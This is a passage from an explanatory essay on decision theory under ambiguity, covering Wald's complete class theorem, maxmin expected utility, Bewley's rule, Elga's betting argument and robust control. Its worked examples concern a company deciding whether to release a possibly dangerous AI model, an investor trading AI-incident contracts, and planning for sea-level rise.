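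2. Let the company randomise. If it releases with a known probability and otherwise holds, its expected losses lie on the straight line between those two points. Mixtures of all three options fill in a triangle. The set of attainable losses is therefore *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
3. Pick an undominated point in this set and call it *r*. No attainable point has lower losses than *r* in both states, so *r* lies on the lower edge of the set. The region of points that do have lower losses in both states is also convex, and the two regions do not overlap.
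4. Two convex regions that do not overlap can always have a straight line drawn between them, and here the line passes through *r*. Such a line has two weights, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The sum *a*₁ × (loss if safe) + *a*₂ × (loss if catastrophe) is at least as large at every attainable point as it is at *r*, and no larger anywhere in the region below.
5. Neither weight can be negative. If *a*₁ were negative, the sum would grow without limit as one moved left through the region below, which contradicts step 4. The weights are not both zero either, so dividing them by their total gives two non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are a prior.
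6. Under this prior, the weighted sum is the expected loss. By step 4, no attainable option has a lower expected loss than *r*.

With more states, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line, and the argument is otherwise the same. When the menu is finite, we can also choose the line so that every weight is positive. Conversely, if an option is best under a prior that gives every state positive probability, nothing can dominate it, because a dominating option would have a lower expected loss.

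On the company's graph, the edge between holding and releasing has weights of 99% and 1%, which matches the earlier 1% threshold. At the corner where the company holds, the line can pivot through every probability of catastrophe from 1% to 100%, which is the implied interval for holding. The small trial isn't on the lower edge, because releasing with a probability of 0.6% and otherwise holding gives expected losses of −0.06 and 5.94, both lower than the trial's.

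That explains why no prior fitted the trial. If the minimax-regret company may randomise, releasing with a probability of 1% reduces its largest expected regret from 9.95 to 9.9. This choice fits a 1% probability of catastrophe.

### What the theorem needs

Without randomisation, the attainable set is just three points. The trial is then undominated, since neither releasing nor holding is better in both states, but no prior makes it best, so the theorem does not hold.

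It also matters that the probabilities are positive. Someone certain that the model is safe has no reason to prefer a release with a free emergency shut-off to one without. Both are best under her prior, even though the release with the shut-off would be better in a catastrophe.

When there are infinitely many states, an undominated rule may match no prior. Hoff's example is the average of repeated measurements with normally distributed errors, such as several readings of an object's length. If the true value could be any number, the average is the minimax estimate, but any prior would give an estimate at least slightly different from it. The average is only the limit of the estimates from wider and wider priors. The seed problem also has infinitely many states, since θ can be any number from 0 to 1, but its minimax rule does match a prior.

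With finitely many states, an undominated rule always fits some prior, but Chaganty (1986) shows in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* that a given prior may have no best rule. In one of his examples, a statistician can reduce her loss in one state by any amount if she accepts an equal increase in the other. If she gives the states probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, each trade in favour of the likelier state lowers her expected loss, so no option is best. Chaganty guarantees a minimax rule by requiring the set of attainable losses to have a lower boundary and to include it.

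Even where the conditions hold, fitting some prior is a weak requirement. An estimator that ignores the seeds and always reports 30% is undominated, because no other estimator has zero error when the proportion is exactly 30%. Rougier adds that someone who learns that her rule is dominated may not know which rule dominates it, so she can reasonably keep using hers. Statisticians do this with maximum likelihood, which remains their standard method of estimation although they have known for decades that it is dominated in some problems with several unknown averages.

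### Kuzmics's argument

In *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, the economist Christoph Kuzmics (2017) applies the theorem to people who dislike ambiguity. He calls someone "Waldian" if she makes decisions as Wald's statistician does. Her preferences may conflict with expected utility, but she "always chooses as if she was a subjective expected utility maximizer", even if she follows the minimax rule. The University of Graz's publications page lists an earlier version under the bolder title "A rational ambiguity averse person will never display her ambiguity aversion".

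Under maximin, maxmin expected utility and most other models of ambiguity aversion, a chooser never selects an option if another one on the menu is better in every state. If she can randomise, the menu includes every mixture of options, so no mixture is better in every state than whatever she selects. Steps 3 to 6 of the proof then give a prior that fits her choice. Greinecker and Kuzmics (2022), in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, trace this version of the result to a 1984 lemma by the game theorist David Pearce. They note that it does not cover a few models in which a person may choose an option that is worse than another in every state, and they think those models lack appeal as guides to good decisions.

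If Kuzmics is right, an observer can fit a prior to any choice by such a person. But he doesn't claim that she believes that prior, and the seed example shows that it may have little to do with her opinions. His argument also depends on her being able to randomise, keep to the result, and plan her choices together.

The statistician in the seed example does not need to randomize. Given two estimates, she can report their average, which under squared-error loss is never worse than choosing between them by a coin toss. But a company cannot average releasing a model and holding it back. It can offer a small trial or delay the release, but these are separate options with their own payoffs. They may be worse than choosing at random between releasing the model and holding it back, and the trial is worse in this example.

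People who dislike ambiguity may not want the lottery. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) shows that the value of randomising depends on whether the person believes it removes the effects of uncertainty. If the model is dangerous, a 0.6% chance of releasing it is still a chance of disaster, and a company might care about that chance rather than the average. There is also little evidence that most people seek to randomise. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney), which reports an experiment registered in 2025, found that less than 15% of observations fitted a real preference for mixing, while about 75% fitted ordinary preferences with some noise.

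Commitment is harder for governments and companies. Suppose the minimax-regret company decides by drawing one ball from a hundred, and draws the one that means "release". It still has the same options as before the draw, and releasing outright has a possible regret of 990, so by its own rule it should draw again. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, describe the same problem with a coin. An ambiguity-averse person who can't commit will want to keep flipping, and may end up taking the option that the coin was meant to replace.

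The statistician also has to commit in advance, although she has no coin. Suppose that 60 of her 100 seeds have sprouted and she only now applies the worst-case rule. The result rules out only the proportions 0 and 1. Over all the proportions in between, the estimate that minimizes the largest possible error is one half, and it would also have been one half if 90 had sprouted. Her estimate under Wald's rule depends on the data only because she chooses the whole formula before seeing them and then keeps to it. Scientists can make this commitment by publishing a protocol in advance. A government could bind itself by law to a lottery over dangerous technologies, but it would then have to defend releasing a model on the basis of a random draw.

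### Choices made together

The remaining condition is that people who make more than one choice consider those choices together. The maxmin expected utility company held the model back and then refused to pay 0.5 for a contract worth 100 if the model proved dangerous. No single prior fits both choices, but this does not contradict Kuzmics's argument, because the company considered the offers one at a time.

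Suppose the company had known about both from the start, and that the contract would pay whether or not it released the model. It could buy the contract and release the model with 10% probability.

| | The model is safe | The model causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Hold and refuse the contract | 0 | 0 |
| Buy, and release with a 10% chance | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −99 + 99.5 = 0.5 |

The second plan is better in both states, so the company would no longer hold and refuse. This plan is the best under maxmin expected utility, and it fits a single prior of exactly 1%. At that probability, releasing and holding are equally good and the contract is worth buying. The prior lies within the company's set, which runs from 0.1% to 5%. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that, for the trading decisions they study, a fitting prior always exists among the members of the chooser's set and their averages.

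So whether one prior fits all of the company's choices depends partly on when the company learns of them. Kuzmics (2012), in *Inferring preferences from choices under uncertainty*, an early version of the argument, extends it to whole sets of decisions. If people can randomise and they handle known odds in the standard way, no experiment can reveal a departure from expected utility. But a government cannot list in advance every technology it will have to rule on, and different agencies will make many of the decisions.

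Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, tested whether people combine their choices even when it is easy. Their subjects could bet on a chip from a bag with one red and one blue chip, or from a bag with an unknown mixture, which paid slightly more (€10.20 instead of €10). When subjects picked a colour and made one bet, about half chose the known bag. No prior fits that choice, because under any prior at least one colour has a chance of 50% or more in the unknown bag, which also pays more. Other subjects made a choice for each colour, and a die determined which choice counted. Anyone who took the unknown bag both times had a 50% chance of €10.20 whatever was in it. Only 25% to 29% of choices in these groups showed the same aversion to the unknown bag.

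Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated their choices as one plan, and the other half treated each choice separately. In a follow-up, they filled the unknown bag only after subjects had made their single bet, which removed any benefit from tossing an imaginary coin. Behaviour did not change, so subjects had apparently not been randomising in their heads. Kuzmics and colleagues found that some people chose a dominated bet even when the experimenters offered to toss a real coin for them.

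## An investor who will neither buy nor sell: maxmin expected utility

Someone who treats each choice separately may turn down a bet and then turn down the opposite bet too. A single prior rarely explains this, because when one side of a bet is bad value, the other side is usually good value at the same odds. Maxmin expected utility does explain it. This is the rule that led the AI company to hold its model back and also refuse a cheap contract on a catastrophe. Gilboa and Schmeidler laid the rule's foundations in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; final version 1989).

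Under their rule, the value of an option *f* is

*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]

where *C* is the set of priors, *u* is utility and E*ₚ* is the average under the prior *P*. An option's value is thus its lowest expected utility over the set, and the chooser takes the option with the highest value. If *C* contains only one prior, this is ordinary expected utility. If *C* contains every possible prior, an option is worth only as much as its worst outcome, and the rule becomes plain maximin.

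### The axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, start from conditions on a person's preferences. They prove that the conditions hold exactly when some utility function and some set of priors reproduce those preferences through the formula. Most of the conditions also belong to expected utility theory. For example, the person can compare any two options, and if one option is at least as good as another in every state, she likes it at least as much. The conditions that differ from expected utility theory concern mixtures.

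Expected utility requires *independence*. If the investor prefers *f* to *g*, she must also prefer a coin toss between *f* and a third option, *h*, to a coin toss between *g* and *h*, whatever *h* is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* has the same result in every state. They call this weaker condition *certainty-independence*.

They weaken the condition because *h* might be a hedge. Their example is an urn from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, which holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A person is indifferent between winning $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red and winning $100 if it is black. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Under full independence, the coin toss should be worth as much to her as either bet. But someone who dislikes unknown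 odds may prefer the coin toss, and certainty-independence allows that preference.

A further condition, *uncertainty aversion*, comes from Schmeidler's earlier work. It requires that if she is indifferent between two options, she likes a mixture of them, such as a coin toss between them, at least as much as either. Laeven and Stadje (2024), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, describe this as trading ambiguity for chance. Their own theory replaces the coin toss with diversification, meaning that the person holds some of each option.

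Gilboa and Schmeidler also prove that only one closed, convex set *C* fits the person's preferences, unless she is indifferent between all options. (A convex set that contains 0.1% and 5% also contains everything in between.) An observer who knew all her preferences could therefore calculate her set of priors, much as he could calculate a single prior for Savage's chooser. But these need not be the probabilities she considers plausible. She might think anything up to 10% plausible and, being only moderately pessimistic, choose as if the limit were 5%.

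### Two prices for one contract

Suppose a contract pays $100 if a severe AI incident occurs within a year. An investor's set of priors for the incident ranges from 0.1% to 5%, and her utility is proportional to money at these stakes. She can buy one contract, sell one or do nothing. If she sells, she receives the price now and must pay $100 if the incident occurs.

Buying at *x* dollars has an expected gain of 100*p* − *x*, which is lowest when *p* is 0.1%. Selling has an expected gain of *x* − 100*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 5%. Doing nothing has an expected gain of 0 under every prior.

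| Price | Lowest expected gain from buying | Lowest expected gain from selling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | +$0.05 | −$4.95 | Buy |
| $1 | −$0.90 | −$4.00 | Neither |
| $4 | −$3.90 | −$1.00 | Neither |
| $6 | −$5.90 | +$1.00 | Sell |

She is willing to buy at $0.10 or less and to sell at $5 or more, but between those prices she will do neither. An investor with a single prior of 2% would buy below $2, sell above $2, and be indifferent only at exactly $2.

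Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, proved that such a gap exists for assets in general. Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009), in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, restate the theorem: the investor buys when the price is below the asset's lowest expected value over her priors, sells when it is above the highest, and otherwise holds no position. In their example, taken from Mukerji and Tallon, an asset pays either 1 or 3, and the investor's probability for the higher payment ranges from 40% to 70%, so the asset's expected value ranges from 1.8 to 2.4. She does not trade at prices in between.

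If investors can trade very small amounts, risk aversion does not create a range of prices at which they neither buy nor sell, because even a cautious investor gains by buying a little of an asset priced below its expected value under her probabilities. As Greinecker and Kuzmics explain, standard theory therefore predicts that almost everyone should trade shares, yet most households own none. Dow and Werlang's result became a popular explanation for this discrepancy.

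### What a refusal discloses

Dividing the investor's two price limits by $100 gives 0.1% and 5%, the ends of her set of priors. So if she refuses to trade at any price between these limits, she reveals an interval of probabilities, even though she has not stated any odds.

A single refusal reveals much less. If she turns down both sides at $1, the only single prior that fits is 1%, so the interval implied by that refusal is a single point. If she turns down both sides at $4, only 4% fits. No single prior fits both refusals, but any set that extends from 1% or lower to 4% or higher does. An observer can learn where the set ends by finding the prices at which she starts to trade. Experimenters have measured such intervals with laboratory bets on urns.

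Outside the laboratory, trading costs can produce the same gap. Suppose another investor has a single prior of 2.55%, but each trade costs him $2.45 in fees and effort. He too buys at $0.10 or less and sells at $5 or more. Anyone who wants to infer a set of priors from a refusal to trade has to rule out such costs first.

An investor who dislikes ambiguity does not always refuse to trade. Greinecker and Kuzmics describe one who averages over her priors but gives extra weight to the unfavourable ones, as in the "smooth" model of ambiguity aversion. The asset in their example will be worth either 1 or −1, and she considers a 25% and a 75% chance of the higher value equally likely. She trades at almost every price, but in small amounts. At a price of −0.1, an ordinary investor with the same average belief would buy the maximum of one unit, while the ambiguity-averse investor would buy about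 0.04 units if her coefficient of ambiguity aversion were 10.

### The prior that changes with the option

The same arithmetic applies to the AI company's decision about its model. Releasing gets worse as *p* rises, so the worst-case prior is the top of the set, 5%. If every option the company ever considered got worse as catastrophe became more likely, it would make exactly the same choices as an expected-utility maximiser that was sure the chance was 5%. It would release any model whose safe release was worth more than about 52, whereas a company following plain maximin would never release one.

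The difference appears when the company considers something that pays off in a catastrophe, like the contract it refused. The worst-case prior for that contract is 0.1%, the bottom of the set. Expected utility is a straight line in *p*, so its lowest point is always at one end of the set. The slope determines which end, and no single prior can be at both.

The worst-case prior also depends on what else the chooser counts. Suppose an AI incident would cost a country 1,000, and a response unit that costs 1 would reduce this loss by 100. Under expected utility, the unit is worth funding if *p* is above 1%. A government that uses maxmin expected utility with the same set of priors can reach either answer:

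| What the government counts | Without the unit | With the unit | Worst-case prior | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's whole situation | −50 | −46 | 5% | Fund it |
| Only the change the unit makes | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1% | Do not fund it |

Counting the whole situation fits the theory better, since utility is supposed to cover everything the chooser cares about. But agencies usually assess a project by its own costs and benefits. This shortcut is harmless under expected utility, because subtracting the same background loss from both options doesn't change the difference between them. Under maxmin expected utility, the shortcut makes the government use the optimistic end of the range instead of the pessimistic end, without any new evidence about AI.

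The result also depends heavily on who decides which probabilities are credible enough to include in the set. If the set's upper bound were 0.9%, releasing would be worth at least 1 under every prior in it, and the company would release.

### Bewley's rule: keep the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different use for a set of priors in 1986. His *Knightian Decision Theory* drops the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. She prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in her set. If different priors give different rankings, she has no preference. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she stays with the status quo unless she prefers an alternative to it.

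An investor who starts without a contract behaves much the same under Bewley's rule as under maxmin expected utility. She buys below $0.10, sells above $5 and otherwise does nothing. But the rules differ if she already owns a contract and someone offers her $1 for it. Under maxmin expected utility she sells, because the contract is worth only $0.10 in the worst case and the dollar is certain. Under Bewley's rule she keeps the contract, because a prior of 5% makes it worth $5.

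The AI company's decision likewise depends on where it starts, even though the evidence and the utilities are the same. If it has not released its model, the 5% prior is enough to stop the release. If it released the model before learning of the possible catastrophe, the 0.1% prior is enough to stop a withdrawal, because at that probability leaving the model on the market is worth 9. A company following maxmin expected utility would not release the model in the first case and would withdraw it in the second.

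Bewley's rule therefore avoids singling out a worst-case prior, but it requires someone to specify the status quo. In AI, people often disagree about what that is. A developer may regard continued progress as the status quo and a pause as the change, while a critic may regard the existing world as the status quo and each new model as a change. If the priors disagree about which option is better, the choice of status quo determines the decision.

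Bewley's unanimity rule and maxmin expected utility are closely related. Cerreia-Vioglio (2016), in *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences*, describes a theorem that Gilboa, Schmeidler and two colleagues proved in 2010. It concerns a person who is sure of some rankings, which follow Bewley's unanimity condition, but who must also be able to choose when she is unsure. Her choices must never reverse a ranking she is sure of. She must also be cautious, taking a certain option over an uncertain one unless she is sure that the uncertain one is at least as good. Together with some standard conditions, these requirements imply that she follows maxmin expected utility with the same set of priors. Cerreia-Vioglio shows that a weaker form of caution allows less pessimistic rules. So the evidence might justify the set of priors, but she judges each option by its worst prior because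 of her attitude to uncertainty.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no perfectly rational person has a set of priors in place of a single one. He imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession, on a proposition such as rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

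She knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather between them. Taking both bets guarantees her $5, so refusing both is worse whatever happens. Anyone with a single prior takes at least one, because bet A has a positive expected payoff below 60% and bet B has one above 40%. But suppose her probabilities of rain range from 10% to 80%. If she judges each bet alone by its worst case, she refuses both, because bet A has an expected loss of $5 at 80% and bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10%.

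The investor in the AI contract could make the same mistake if she considers offers one at a time. Suppose one dealer offers to sell her the contract for $1 and another offers to buy one from her for $4. She would refuse each offer on its own, even though accepting both would make her $3 whether or not there is an incident.

Some theorists accept that a person may refuse both bets. Elga cites the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that a rational person need not use the same probability in two separate decisions. Elga finds this implausible and asks readers to picture someone turning down a guaranteed $5, but he admits that he has no further argument against Levi's view.

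Elga does argue against several attempts to avoid the double refusal. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But if the evidence is too poor to support an exact probability, it would be odd for it to support an exact price of $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows her range to 60–80%, so that she would accept bet B. Elga objects that her refusal is no evidence about rain.

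A more promising idea is that when she refuses bet A, she should plan to accept bet B and then keep to the plan, as the statistician with her seeds had to do. Elga compares the investor with someone who is offered only bet B. When they decide about bet B, both face the same possible gains and losses, and neither cares about anything else. He concludes that rationality cannot require one of them to accept while allowing the other to refuse. Defenders of "resolute choice" disagree, because people who keep to their plans do better over the whole sequence.

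### Looking ahead

Elga's argument has a gap when applied to maxmin expected utility. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the payoff from bet A depends on what the person will do about bet B, and that she can foresee what she will do. Elga acknowledged the problem in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich.

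She can reason backwards from the second offer:

1. If she has accepted bet A, adding bet B gives her a certain $5, while keeping bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. She will accept bet B.
2. If she has refused bet A, bet B alone has a lowest expected value of −$7.50. She will refuse it and end with nothing.
3. Accepting bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so she accepts it.

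She takes both bets and collects the $5. The investor would likewise accept both dealers' offers if she knew they were coming. Elga conceded that the rule escapes his criticism, so the criticism applies mainly when offers come as a surprise or the chooser does not look ahead.

Looking ahead has its own drawback, as Elga notes, because a person following this rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose she can bet on a fair coin, winning $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $1, so she would take it. But before she decides, a friend offers to tell her whether the coin "matches" tomorrow's weather (heads matches rain, and tails matches a dry day). If it matches, the chance of heads becomes the chance of rain, which is anywhere from 10% to 80%. If it does not, the chance of heads becomes the chance of a dry day, which is anywhere from 20% to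 90%. Either way, the bet now has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she would refuse it. Because she can foresee this, she would pay up to $1 not to be told.

Someone with a single prior would never pay to avoid free information in a case like this. A government that followed the rule might in principle decline to commission a safety test because it expected the result to make its probabilities less precise. This is a fair criticism of the rule, but it is a different fault from giving up a guaranteed profit.

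### Limit orders

Dow and Werlang's investor knows the price when she decides. In many markets she can instead leave a *limit order*, an instruction to buy if the price turns out low enough or sell if it turns out high enough. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that allowing such orders removes the observable difference between her and an expected-utility maximiser.

Suppose the price of the AI contract is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $5.10, and gives her no information about the chance of an incident. She could leave an order that copies what she would do at each known price, which is to buy below $0.10, sell above $5 and otherwise do nothing. Or she could leave a simpler order to buy below $2.55 and sell above it. The orders differ only when the price is between $0.10 and $5. In that range, under the simpler order, she buys half the time, at an average price of about $1.33, and sells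 half the time, at an average of about $3.78. She is as likely to be owed the $100 as to owe it, so the payout cancels on average. Because she buys for less than she sells for, her expected profit is about $1.20, whether or not the incident occurs.

The order with the gap is therefore worse in both states, so under maxmin expected utility she would choose the simple order, which is also best for someone with a single prior of 2.55%. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that the result does not depend on these simplifications. It holds for risk-averse investors, for prices that carry information, and for investors who are also unsure how prices relate to final values. In each case, some expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk would leave the same order.

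But the matching prior may be a poor guide to what she thinks of AI. If the price could be anything from $0 to $8, her best threshold would be $4, and the order would fit a prior of 4%. If it could be anything from $0 to $2, the threshold would be $1 and the prior 1%. In this example the prior follows the middle of the price range as long as that falls within her set, even though the prices carry no information about incidents. The seed estimator's prior followed the sample size in the same way.

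The result also holds only if she leaves the order in place. If the price is $2, her order buys the contract, but by then the purchase has a lowest expected value of −$1.90 and she would like to cancel. Greinecker and Kuzmics therefore describe limit orders as commitment devices. Stockbrokers widely offer limit orders, yet many households own no shares. Perhaps something other than ambiguity keeps those households out of the market, or perhaps they judge each price as it comes, as about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects in Baillon and colleagues' experiment did with their bets.

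Greinecker and Kuzmics also consider an investor who assumes the worst separately at each price, even when she leaves her order in advance. She might refuse to trade across the whole range of prices. This behavior also fits a single prior, that of someone who believes the market is always right and so puts the chance of an incident at 1% if the contract costs $1 and 4% if it costs $4. With that prior, she would expect no profit from buying or selling at any price. An observer could not tell from her orders alone whether she had no idea of the odds or trusted the market's.

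## Setting the worst case for sea-level rise: where the bounds come from

Before applying a worst-case rule, someone must set limits on which states or priors to include. Sea-level rise has an unusually long record of such limits, because scientists have published upper projections since the 1980s and coastal planners use them as worst cases.

In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018), Garner, Weiss and colleagues collected 74 studies. Upper projections for 2100 were 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s, fell to 0.6 to 0.9 metres by 2007, and have ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 metres since 2013. Central estimates changed much less. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has usually given lower maxima than individual studies.

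| IPCC report | Highest main projection | How its authors treated the ice sheets |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.10 m | Assumed that they would stay stable |
| 1996 | 0.94 m | Little change; lower mainly because they projected less warming |
| 2001 | 0.88 m | Left out faster ice flow in West Antarctica as very unlikely to matter this century |
| 2007 | 0.59 m | Left out faster ice flow in Greenland and West Antarctica |
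| 2013 | 0.98 m | Included some faster flow, but not a runaway retreat |

These maxima do not all measure the same thing. The 2013 figure, 0.98 metres, is the top of a "likely" range, which covers roughly the middle two-thirds of outcomes on a path of very high emissions. A planner who takes it as the worst case ignores about one outcome in six on that path. Her use of maximin depends on a probability even if she assigns none herself, because the IPCC used one to set the upper bound.

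In 2013, they also left out most of the possible effect of marine ice sheet instability, in which ice resting on ground below sea level retreats faster and faster. They thought it might add several tenths of a metre but, according to Garner and colleagues, omitted it because they could not estimate its likelihood precisely.

Later estimates of the maximum still differ. In 2022, researchers put the high end at 1.3 to 1.6 metres under strong warming, according to Utrecht University's *New high-end estimate of sea-level rise projections for 2100 and 2300*. Mansfield (2025), in *Global sea levels could rise up to 1.9 meters by 2100*, reports a 90% range of 0.5 to 1.9 metres from a team in Singapore and the Netherlands, and gives the latest UN range as 0.6 to 1.0 metres. But Xinhua's *Antarctica offers 30-50 year window to plan for sea level rise* (2026) cites the IPCC for a possible rise of more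 than 2 metres. The IPCC's 2021 report has two sets of projections, and the higher set includes processes in which the IPCC had low confidence.

### Emissions, parameters and model structure

Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, identify future emissions, model parameter values and model structure as the three main sources of uncertainty that anyone setting a worst case must consider. They say the choice of a "plausible upper bound" is often subjective. Setting it too low makes planners overconfident, and setting it too high wastes money.

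The choice of emissions path can matter most. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the paths that climate modellers will use in their next round of simulations. They dropped the highest path from the previous round as implausible because renewable energy had become cheaper, governments had adopted climate policies and recent emissions had been lower than that path assumed. They define a plausible path as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", acknowledge that this is a subjective judgment, and decline to give any path a probability. Even on the new, lower high path, temperatures could still rise by more than 4°C by 2100, according to WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

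Lin (2026), in *Committed Antarctic Ice Sheet mass loss*, describes a study that kept only the simulated futures consistent with satellite measurements since 2002. In the highest of these, Antarctica adds 25 centimetres to sea level by 2100. Of more than twenty assumptions, three mattered most: how the large ice shelves respond to a warmer ocean, how easily the ice slides over rock, and how fast the surrounding air and water warm.

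Even when scientists agree on a range for each parameter, they still have to decide which combinations to allow. Suppose that each of three parameters has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper limit. If they are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they always exceed their limits together, it is one in 20. A worst case that sets all three at their limits could be extremely rare or fairly ordinary, and a planner can't tell which from the three ranges alone.

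A model can simulate only the processes built into it. Glaciologists used to assume that seawater stops at a narrow line where a glacier begins to float. UC Irvine (2026) announced a model of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier that replaces this line with a zone several kilometres wide, where warm water gets under the ice. This change doubled the glacier's projected contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, to as much as 30 millimetres, without any extra warming.

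*The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6* (Slangen, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) traces how the IPCC handled two other contested inputs. In 2013 the IPCC rejected estimates from a survey of experts because nobody had documented the experts' reasoning. In 2019 it left the collapse of tall ice cliffs out of its main projections because the simulations had too much surface melting. In 2021 it used both, but only in the low-confidence projections.

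### A missing state and an included one

A hypothetical town must choose between a low sea wall, which costs 10 and protects against a rise of up to 1 metre, and a high one, which costs 30 and protects against a rise of up to 2 metres. A flood over the wall would cost 500.

| | Rise below 1 m | Rise of 1 to 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | −10 | −510 |
| High wall | −30 | −30 |

If the town's scientists leave out the second column, maximin favours the low wall, because the walls then differ only in cost. The town acts as if a rise above 1 metre had zero probability, even if the scientists don't believe this. The IPCC warned in 2007 that faster ice flow could greatly increase the rise, but a town that took 0.59 metres as its maximum would have ignored that warning.

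If they include the second column, maximin favours the high wall, whereas expected utility favours it only if the chance of the larger rise is above 4%. As with the AI company, maximin treats the worst state on the list as if it were nearly certain. So if a scientist raises her estimate of a process's probability slightly, but just enough to include it, its weight in the town's decision can go from zero to almost one.

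### Hansen and Sargent's penalty

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed the most explicit way of setting such limits. They had in mind a central bank that regards its one model of the economy as only approximately right and wants a policy that still works if the model is somewhat wrong. In the version that Dominitz and Manski (2026) summarise in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, the bank considers all the models within a fixed distance of its own and applies a minimax rule, so it needs no probabilities over them.

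Another version replaces the fixed distance with a penalty. The chooser starts from a baseline prior, *p*(*s*), which gives a probability to each state *s*. She then values an option at the lowest figure that any alternative prior *q* can produce for

(expected utility under *q*) + θ × (distance of *q* from *p*)

The distance is the *relative entropy*, the sum over all states of *q*(*s*) × ln[*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)]. It is zero when the two priors are the same and grows as they diverge. A large θ keeps *q* close to the baseline, and as θ approaches zero the rule becomes maximin over the states with a positive baseline probability.

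At the lowest figure, shifting a little probability from one state to another makes no difference to the total. This means that *u*(*s*) + θ ln[*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)] is the same in every state, where *u*(*s*) is the option's utility. Rearranging gives

*q*(*s*) proportional to *p*(*s*) · exp(−*u*(*s*)/θ)

The formula gives bad outcomes more weight than the baseline does. It multiplies each state's baseline probability by a factor that is larger the worse the option does in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

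Suppose the AI company's baseline probability of catastrophe is 0.5%. Releasing has an expected utility of 5 at that probability, so a company that fully trusted its baseline would release. A catastrophe is 1,000 worse than a safe release, so the tilt multiplies the odds of catastrophe by exp(1000/θ). We can work out which θ turns 0.5% into 5%:

1. A probability of 0.5% means odds of 1 to 199, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19.
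2. The odds must therefore rise by a factor of 199/19, or about 10.47.
3. The natural logarithm of 10.47 is about 2.349, so θ is 1000/2.349, or about 426.

At 5%, releasing has an expected utility of −40. The penalty adds back about 30, for a value of −9.7. Holding is worth 0 in both states, so its prior isn't tilted. The company holds because 0 is higher than −9.7.

| θ | Tilted probability of catastrophe | Value of releasing | Choice |
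|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.5% | 5 | Release |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.4 | Release |
| 426 | 5% | −9.7 | Hold |
| 200 | 43% | −100 | Hold |

When θ is 1,000, the company releases even though the tilted probability is above the 1% threshold, because the penalty outweighs the expected loss. So the company's choice need not be the best one under the tilted prior.

The tilted probability is also not a forecast, because it changes with the size of the loss even when the company's baseline probability stays at 0.5%. If θ stays at 426 but the catastrophe is worth −90 instead of −990, the tilted probability is only 0.63%. If the catastrophe is worth −9,990, it is almost 100%.

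### Choosing θ by what data could reveal

θ is hard to choose directly. Hansen and Sargent suggest imagining a statistician who has to decide from the available data whether the baseline or the tilted model is true, and picks whichever makes the data more probable. The *detection error probability* is the average of her probabilities of being wrong under each model. It is 50% if the data are no help, and close to zero if she can easily tell the models apart. The chooser picks a detection error probability that seems reasonable, often 10% or 20%, and sets θ to match.

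The company could apply this test to a record of earlier releases, if those releases were independent of each other and comparable to the new one.

| Comparable releases on record | Error in telling 0.5% from 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 6% |

With a cut-off of 10%, the company would still have to take the 5% model seriously after 50 releases. After 100, it could tell the models apart too easily, so it would choose a larger θ and guard against a smaller range of models. With no comparable releases, the statistician can't distinguish the baseline from any alternative, however pessimistic, so the calibration sets no limit and the company could tilt all the way to maximin.

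Ice-sheet models have the same problem. In a study reported by Xinhua, Felicity McCormack's team found that models that reproduce current Antarctic ice loss can give reliable projections for 30 to 50 years, but are less reliable later in the century, when rapid retreat becomes more likely. Two models may therefore fit the satellite record equally well but disagree about 2100. Still, the record sometimes helps researchers choose between models. The UC Irvine researchers prefer their wider zone partly because older models could not reproduce how fast Thwaites has changed.

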